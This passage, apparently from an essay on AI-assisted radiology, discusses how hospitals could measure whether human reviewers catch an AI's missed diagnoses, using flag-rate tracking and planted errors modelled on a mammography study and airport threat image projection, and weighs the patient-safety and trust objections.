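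Tracking how many patients the AI flags takes almost no work, but the result is ambiguous. In the example, flags would fall from 1,400 to 1,300 per 10,000 X-rays if the AI's miss rate rose to 30%. They would fall by nearly as much if the AI were working normally and the number of patients with disease dropped from 500 to 390. To tell a malfunction from a healthier group of patients, someone would have to look at the case mix and then read a sample of the X-rays.

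### Should hospitals plant errors in real work?

These methods examine the AI, so none of them measures the checker's catch rate. The best way to measure it under ordinary conditions is with seeded errors. Airports already do something similar, with X-ray machines that can insert pictures of weapons and other threats into images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance on the job. But screeners recognise some of the pictures as artificial, and others show a threat in a place too obvious for a terrorist to use, so catching these shows little about a screener's ability to catch a real threat.

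Hospitals could reduce this problem by reusing cases in which the AI missed a disease that later tests revealed. These cases would be realistic, but they would leave out any disease that nobody has found yet.

Planting errors could hurt patients if the hospital alters the AI's output for an actual patient, since the reviewer might miss the error and someone might forget to remove it. The mammography experiment avoided this risk by using 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, under invented names and record numbers. The researchers added these to the work of 14 radiologists over nine months and blocked the planted cases from producing an official result. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a plant. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* suggests that hospitals could use this method for routine audits.

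Planting errors suits screening better than emergencies. Those radiologists were reading batches of mammograms hours or days after the examinations, so no one had to act on a planted case immediately. A radiologist who sees a large bleed on a head CT may phone the ward at once, and a planted scan could then take a surgeon away from a real patient. For emergency scans, it may be safer to plant errors in the next day's review, even if this is less realistic.

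Another objection is that secret tests damage trust. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, assumed that professional radiologists could not be deceived, and told their own participants about the planted targets. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment had agreed to take part, and knew that a study was going on but not which cases belonged to it. A hospital could do the same, and could promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. The results would give it little statistical basis for discipline anyway, since each radiologist in the experiment saw only about eight planted cases, around four of them with cancer.

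Chen and Howe also give a reason not to expect planted errors to make people better checkers. In two laboratory experiments, non-clinicians looked for faint target shapes that appeared in 4% of images. Either two people searched every image, or one person did and the researchers used the time saved to add images with targets, so that 44% contained one. In the second experiment, which used blurred discs resembling tumours, people found more of the real targets when images were added. But they also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

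That is a good argument against using seeded errors to fix the problem, but it applies only weakly to using them to measure it. An audit needs far fewer seeded errors, so it is much less likely to make radiologists more suspicious.

Measuring the catch rate with planted misses still takes time, and the result is imprecise. If the checkers in the X-ray example caught 10 of 50 planted misses, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 10% to 34%. The highest AI miss rate at which checking is no worse than unaided reading would then lie between about 12.8% and 17.7%. A cautious hospital would use the lower figure and return to full readings if its audits showed the AI missing more than that.
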